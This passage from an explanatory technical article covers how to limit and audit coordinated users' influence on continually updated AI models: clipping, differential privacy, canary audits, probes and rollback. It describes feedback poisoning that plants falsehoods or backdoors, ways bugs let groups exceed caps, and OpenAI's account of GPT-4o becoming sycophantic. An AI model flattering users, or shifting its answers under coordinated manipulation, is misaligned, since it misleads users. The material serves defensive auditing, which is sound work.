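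| Clipping: endorsement of a false claim after one day, from 50% | 50.2% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| Differential privacy: highest average endorsement rate, from 5% | 5.1% | 7% | Practically 100% |
| Median: shift in a value of 0.6 | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 0.0013 |
| Earned influence: limit on net damage by new accounts | 0.05 | 1 | 50 |
| Confinement: effect on other users | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clipping rows use a threshold and step size of 1. The endorsement rate also assumes the steeper of the two earlier examples, where the claim's log-odds rise by 1,000 per unit of movement. The bound on the weights grows in proportion to the group's size, but the model's answers can change abruptly. With the gentler slope of 10 per unit, 1,000 users would raise endorsement only from 50% to 52.5% in a day.

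The differential privacy guarantee weakens fastest as the group grows. With ε set to 0.017 for everything one user contributes in 30 days, and ignoring δ, a group of 175 can raise the average rate from 5% to about 95% without violating the guarantee. Keeping 1,000 users from raising the rate above 7% would require an ε of about 0.0003.

The median seems the most robust, because 1,000 users are only 1% of the population. The figures assume that honest proposals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and that everyone gives feedback on the same question. But a group can choose a subject that few others rate. If 300 honest users rate answers about some medicine, 20 attackers shift the median by about 0.008, but 1,000 attackers are a majority and can set it wherever they like. The bounds of Kwon and colleagues imply that adding more users doesn't solve the problem either if the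 percentage of hostile users stays the same.

Earned influence works less well against real groups than against fake accounts, because real users may have years of good ratings. In the table, the Influence Limiter gives 20 new accounts a total allowance of 1. But if 1,000 established users each have a balance of 1, together they can do 1,000 units of damage before they lose those balances. The table's limit of 50 doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to net damage.

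### Protest, correction and manipulation

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". They have in mind gig workers, who have different interests from the platform that ranks them and few other ways to influence it. De Toni and colleagues mention DoorDash delivery drivers who agreed to decline badly paid orders, and social media users who shared screenshots of harmful posts to keep the originals from gaining attention. They also mention organised harassment campaigns and players who flood the game store Steam with negative reviews. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risk of intentional manipulation, including coordinated activity.

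Limiting each user's influence on a model can hinder protest as well as manipulation. Solanki and colleagues warn that a firm could adopt privacy measures partly to weaken organised users, although they found no specific evidence of this. But privacy measures can also help protesters by making them harder to identify. In the researchers' model, a group that fears exposure may prefer stronger privacy (a smaller ε) even though the added noise weakens its campaign.

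Raising the critical mass may also burden volunteers more than paid groups. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining a group costs a person *c*. Members receive a benefit *S* from the group's success, and those who stay out still receive a fraction γ of it. A self-interested person joins only if

*S* − *c* > γ × *S*.

When a group corrects an error in a shared model, everyone benefits whether or not they took part, so γ is close to 1 and nobody gains by joining. The correction depends on people who are willing to do some work for others. A company that wants to promote a product can pay people more than *c* to take part.

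None of the methods in the table can distinguish legitimate coordination from manipulation. They use the size of a contribution, its similarity to others or the contributor's record, none of which shows why people acted. If 1,000 users replaced a wrong dose with the right one and another 1,000 did the reverse, the two groups' accounts, timing and numbers of ratings could be identical, and only medical knowledge would show which group was right. Signs of coordination don't help either, since an open campaign by patients may be more obviously organised than a covert one by a company.

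When a sudden surge of similar feedback disputes a factual claim, the operator could keep that feedback out of the next update and ask an outside expert to check the claim. If the users are right, the operator can correct the model directly, so the result doesn't depend on how many people complained. A single user with good evidence could start the same process.

Many protests are about questions that experts cannot settle with facts, such as how often a service should recommend little-known musicians, or whether it is fair to rank freelancers by a certain feature of their resumes. The operator is often a party to the dispute, so it cannot judge independently which campaigns are legitimate. It could let an outside body decide or ask a random sample of users, who would at least not be the campaign's organisers. But a random sample will mostly represent the majority, and a group may have organised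 precisely because the majority does not share its problem.

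## Testing whether the limit holds

The limits described so far were calculated for a procedure that the program updating the model may not follow. Anyone judging an operator's claim, such as an auditor or a large customer, therefore needs to test the program as well as check the proof. For the chat assistant, the operator claims that no 20 accounts acting together can raise the share of answers that endorse a false statement by more than 2 percentage points in 30 days.

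If a planted attack raises that share by 3 points, the claim is false. If it raises the share by 0.5 points, the true maximum is at least 0.5 but could be higher, because a better attack might do more. A proof covers every attack, but it applies only if the code matches the proof.

### Checking that the cap applies to users

The easiest test is to choose a very active account and trace its ratings through the system. One person's ratings may appear under different identifiers on a phone and on the web, or as a series of guest sessions, and each identifier would then get its own cap.

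The tester can next run a single update twice with the same random choices, once with the account and once without it, and compare the sums of the clipped changes before the program adds noise. With *C* = 1, the difference between the two sums should have a length of at most 1. If the length is 4, the program is probably clipping each of the account's five ratings separately.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues automated this kind of comparison for differential privacy software in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026). Their tool records a run on one dataset, then repeats it on a dataset that differs by one person's data while holding the noisy outputs fixed. It flags any step where the two runs differ by more than the program declares. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. One program removed extreme values from the data but then used the original data. Another used its privacy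 budget twice but counted it once, so the real ε could be double the reported one.

Many of the libraries also mishandled "not a number", a value computers use for undefined results. Any comparison with this value is false, so a program that shortens a change only if it is longer than *C* lets the value through. An attacker who controls a phone in federated learning might send it deliberately and ruin the whole average.

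The limit also depends on clipping each contribution before averaging. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, tested a program that averages first and clips afterwards. In the earlier example, where one user's −10 cancelled out 999 others, the average was −0.00001, which is so far below any sensible threshold that clipping would not change it. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a real program that divided each contribution by the batch size before clipping it. If the assistant's program divided by 100,000 first, a threshold of 1 would affect only changes longer than 100,000, so in practice there would be no cap.

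Cebere and colleagues warn that a clean result covers only the datasets and the parts of the program that the test exercised.

### Retraining without one user

The most direct way to measure per-user influence is to train the model with and without one user's data. The tester replays 30 days of recorded feedback both ways and asks each finished model the same questions.

If the program's randomness varies between runs, one pair of runs is not enough. Suppose the endorsement rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 points, the assistant's limit for one account, the tester needs about 1,600 runs with the account and 1,600 without it. Testing accounts in groups takes far fewer runs, since detecting a shift of 2 points, the limit for 20 accounts, needs only five or six runs of each kind.

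This test measures how much a real user changed the model, which may be much less than a hostile user could change it. It also replays feedback that honest users gave to the original model, so it doesn't capture how they would have reacted to the altered one.

### Planting test users

To find out what a hostile user could do, the tester has to act as one. The tester should use a copy of the system and a harmless target, such as a belief in an invented animal. The test accounts follow the same rules as everyone else's, and the tester may examine each new version before choosing the next ratings. Trying several strategies is worthwhile because small changes can matter, as the extra question about the animal did in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues.

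The tester should also run the attack with the cap switched off. If the attack fails without the cap, its failure with the cap on is no evidence that the cap works.

The next step is to repeat the attack with larger groups and compare the results with the stated limits, as in this table of invented results.

| Test accounts | Stated limit (percentage points) | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
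| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 |

The last row shows that the limit fails for single accounts as well as for groups. If 20 accounts together shift the model by 3 points, then when they are added one at a time, at least one of them must shift it by at least 3/20 = 0.15 points. The single-account test missed this because it tested an account acting alone.

### Auditing a stated ε

Differential privacy makes a claim about probabilities, which an auditor can test by guessing. The auditor picks one contribution, often called a *canary*, and trains many models with it and many without it. For each model, the auditor guesses from the model's behaviour whether its training data included the canary. Let *T* be the share of models trained with the canary for which the auditor guesses "included", and *F* the share of the other models for which the auditor makes the same guess. If the claim is true,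 *T* can be at most e^ε × *F* + δ, so the results imply that

ε ≥ ln[(*T* − δ) / *F*].

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this method on a program for training image classifiers with a claimed ε of 0.21. They added one mislabelled image to a set of 60,000 handwritten digits and trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had been trained with the image if its error on that image was below a threshold. They guessed this for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of the others. After a generous allowance for chance, these numbers became 4,491 and 274, so ε had to be above 2.79. The claim was wrong because a scaling mistake made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The team notes that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim, and that a failed attack would not have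 confirmed it.

Other audits have found errors in how people calculate ε. Many developers shuffle the data but report the ε for random sampling. Charles and colleagues had warned that shuffling can protect less, and Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured an ε up to four times the reported one. For one small image model with a stated ε of 1, the audit found at least 3.46 with batches of 100 but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000, so an auditor who tried only the larger batches would have found nothing wrong. Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *SnapAudit*, found that a common formula for the amount of noise gives too little when ε is large.

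#### Audits that need one training run

Nobody can train a large model thousands of times for an audit, so newer methods use many canaries in a single run, including or leaving out each one at random. In *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the auditor measures how far each noisy update points in the direction of each canary and adds up the results over the run. The totals for included and excluded canaries form two bell curves, and the gap between them gives a lower bound on ε. For an image classifier trained with ε = 8, this method gave a lower bound of 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. If the developer had wrongly claimed an ε of 5 for the same training, only the new method would have exposed the error.

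Agrawal and colleagues also extended the method to DP-FTRL, which suits models that keep learning. But the auditor has to see every noisy update, so an outsider needs the operator's cooperation. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detectability without Interference* that many canaries planted together can interfere with one another and weaken the audit.

The choice of canary can matter as much as the method. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audited a user-level guarantee, with a stated ε of about 1.7, for a system that generates synthetic text. Each user's writing determines which of 8,192 candidate texts they vote for, and the operator sees only clipped, noisy totals.

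| Canary and attack | Largest ε shown, restaurant and business reviews | Largest ε shown, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Real user, candidate texts unchanged | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Real user, best attack | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Invented user who writes random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

With realistic users, the audit found less than half the influence the guarantee allows. An attacker can type random strings into a chat window, so an audit meant to detect manipulation should include users who behave in ways no honest person would.

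*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers and sets out three aims for an audit: it should need only a few runs, work without altering the program, and give a result close to the true ε. An audit that misses the third aim can pass a program whose real ε is twice the stated one. Existing methods achieved all three aims for simple procedures, but none did for DP-SGD.

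The very small values of ε that limit manipulation are especially hard to check. The operator needed an ε of 0.017 against 20 accounts. If a bug doubled it to 0.034, even the best possible guesser would be right about 50.8% of the time instead of 50.4%. An auditor who trains one model per guess would need more than 40,000 runs of each kind to detect that difference reliably. For guarantees this strict, checking the clipping and noise inside the program is more practical than testing the finished models.

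### Estimating influence without retraining

If a model is too large to retrain even a few times, the operator can estimate what removing a user would do. The standard tool is the *influence function*, which assumes that training has reached the point where the average error is lowest. Write *g* for the gradient of the user's error at that point, *n* for the number of users, and *H* for a table of curvatures that describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Removing the user then shifts the weights by about

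*H*⁻¹*g* / *n*.

The influence function's estimate is good for one user among many, but it can be badly wrong for a group. Suppose that only 25 people rate answers on some subject and that the model learns the average of their proposals for one weight. If 20 attackers propose 1 and five honest users propose 0, the model learns 0.8. Without the attackers it would learn 0, so they shift the weight by 0.8. The influence function estimates each attacker's shift as (1 − 0.8)/25 = 0.008, or 0.16 for all 20, which is a fifth of the actual shift. The underestimate is worst when a group dominates a subject, which is when the operator most needs an accurate estimate.

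The formula also assumes that the model has settled at a lowest point of its loss, which a continually updated model never does. With billions of weights, the operator can only approximate *H*. The formula leaves out honest users' reactions to the altered model.

A simpler estimate for a single update does not need *H*. The operator calculates the gradient of a false claim's log-odds, which gives the direction of weight change that most increases the model's endorsement of the claim. The gradient's length is the slope, which the earlier examples assumed was 10 or 1,000 per unit of movement. If the measured slope is 10, 20 accounts that can together move the weights by 0.0002 can raise the log-odds by about 0.002 in that update. Comparing the gradient with each account's clipped change also shows which accounts pushed hardest towards the claim. The estimate works well for small movements but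 becomes less reliable for larger ones, because the slope changes as the model learns. Both kinds of estimate are better for finding suspicious accounts than for proving a limit, and an operator should check some of them against real retraining on a smaller model.

### Why good scores can hide a bad update

General benchmarks are poor at detecting targeted attacks because such attacks affect so few of their questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the model normally answers 80% correctly, and 20 questions concern the poisoned subject. Getting all 20 wrong lowers the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about ±0.8 points from the choice of questions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a short test of general knowledge also failed to detect the planted falsehoods.

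A change that affects nearly every conversation can also pass testing. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. The company's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

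Before the release, results from OpenAI's standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the trial users liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

Such trials relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the training. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well on a test of approval, so the trial could hardly reveal that the training had gone too far. Release tests need some evidence that does not come from the feedback used in training. Cursor's checks before each release include a benchmark of coding tasks, which is independent of that feedback but covers only coding.

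OpenAI did not describe an attack. A cap on each user would probably not have prevented the problem, because ordinary users shared the preference for agreeable answers. The operator of a continually updated model has to watch for drift caused by such shared preferences, even if every per-user limit holds.

### Probes and gradual release

A *targeted probe* is a set of questions about one subject that an attacker might choose, such as a medicine's dose or the best product in a category. The operator puts the same questions to the old and new versions and compares the answers. The operator needs about 2,200 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in endorsement from 5% to 7%. Testing 1,000 subjects would therefore take 2.2 million answers from each version. If nothing had changed, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50 of those subjects, so the operator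 should retest flagged subjects before acting.

Testers should compare the current model with a version at least 30 days old. A rise of 2 points in a month is about 0.07 points a day, and detecting that change between one day's version and the next would take more than a million answers. Comparisons with even older versions are also useful, because an attacker may stay just within the monthly limit for a year.

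Probes can't find a falsehood on a subject they don't cover, or a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain. The operator can miss fewer of these by also testing the new version on prompts from recent feedback, especially on subjects with a sudden rise in ratings. Those prompts are likely to include the poisoned ones.

Releasing an update gradually limits how many people a bad version reaches, but it may not reveal a narrow attack. Suppose 1% of the assistant's 100,000 users get the new version first, and these 1,000 people each ask 10 questions a day. If one question in 10,000 concerns the poisoned subject, about one person a day will see the false answer, and that person may believe it. Gradual release is better for finding broad changes such as sycophancy. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add a trial for volunteers. Attackers could volunteer too, so an operator worried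 about manipulation should also include users chosen at random.

### Going back, and removing one user's data

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

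A *rollback* of this kind is harder for a model that updates every few hours. If the operator finds a problem after three days, a system with five-hour rounds will already have built about 14 newer versions on the bad one. To keep the honest feedback from those rounds, the operator has to replay them without the suspicious accounts. This requires a record of the starting version, the ratings used in each update, the accounts that gave them and the program's random choices.

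For a model with a million trainable weights and 100,000 users, storing every account's clipped change would take about 200 gigabytes a day. Storing the day's 500,000 ratings with their conversations would take about 2 gigabytes, assuming 4 kilobytes each, and the operator could recalculate the changes from them when necessary. These records create a privacy risk because they link what people wrote to their accounts. The operator could replace account names with codes, store the key to the codes separately, and delete the records once it no longer needs to undo those updates.

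### What outside rules ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions but not chat assistants in general. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The developer must also take suitable measures against these loops. A separate paragraph on security includes measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The article sets no numerical limit on one user's influence, so a developer would have to choose a limit and justify it.

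The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Developers should check the Act's current text before relying on any of these dates.

US guidance from NIST on differential privacy is voluntary and concerns privacy rather than manipulation, but much of it helps in judging a claimed limit. The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), came out in March 2025. One co-author said in NIST's announcement that the changes since the draft made the language more precise. In the draft, Near and Darais (2023) called user-level protection the safest default and warned that two values of ε can't be compared directly if the guarantees protect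 different units or use different values of δ. They also advised organisations to publish their original privacy parameters. For example, ρ = 0.1 converts to an ε of 1.45 if δ is 0.01, but 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰.

The draft also warned that contribution limits that reset are weaker than a lifetime limit, since a daily limit does not protect a habit that continues from day to day. A daily limit is also weaker against manipulation, because a user can shift the model a little each day. The draft strongly recommended well-tested libraries over custom programs. But Cebere and colleagues found errors in popular libraries, so an operator should still ask which tests a library has passed and run its own tests on the whole system.
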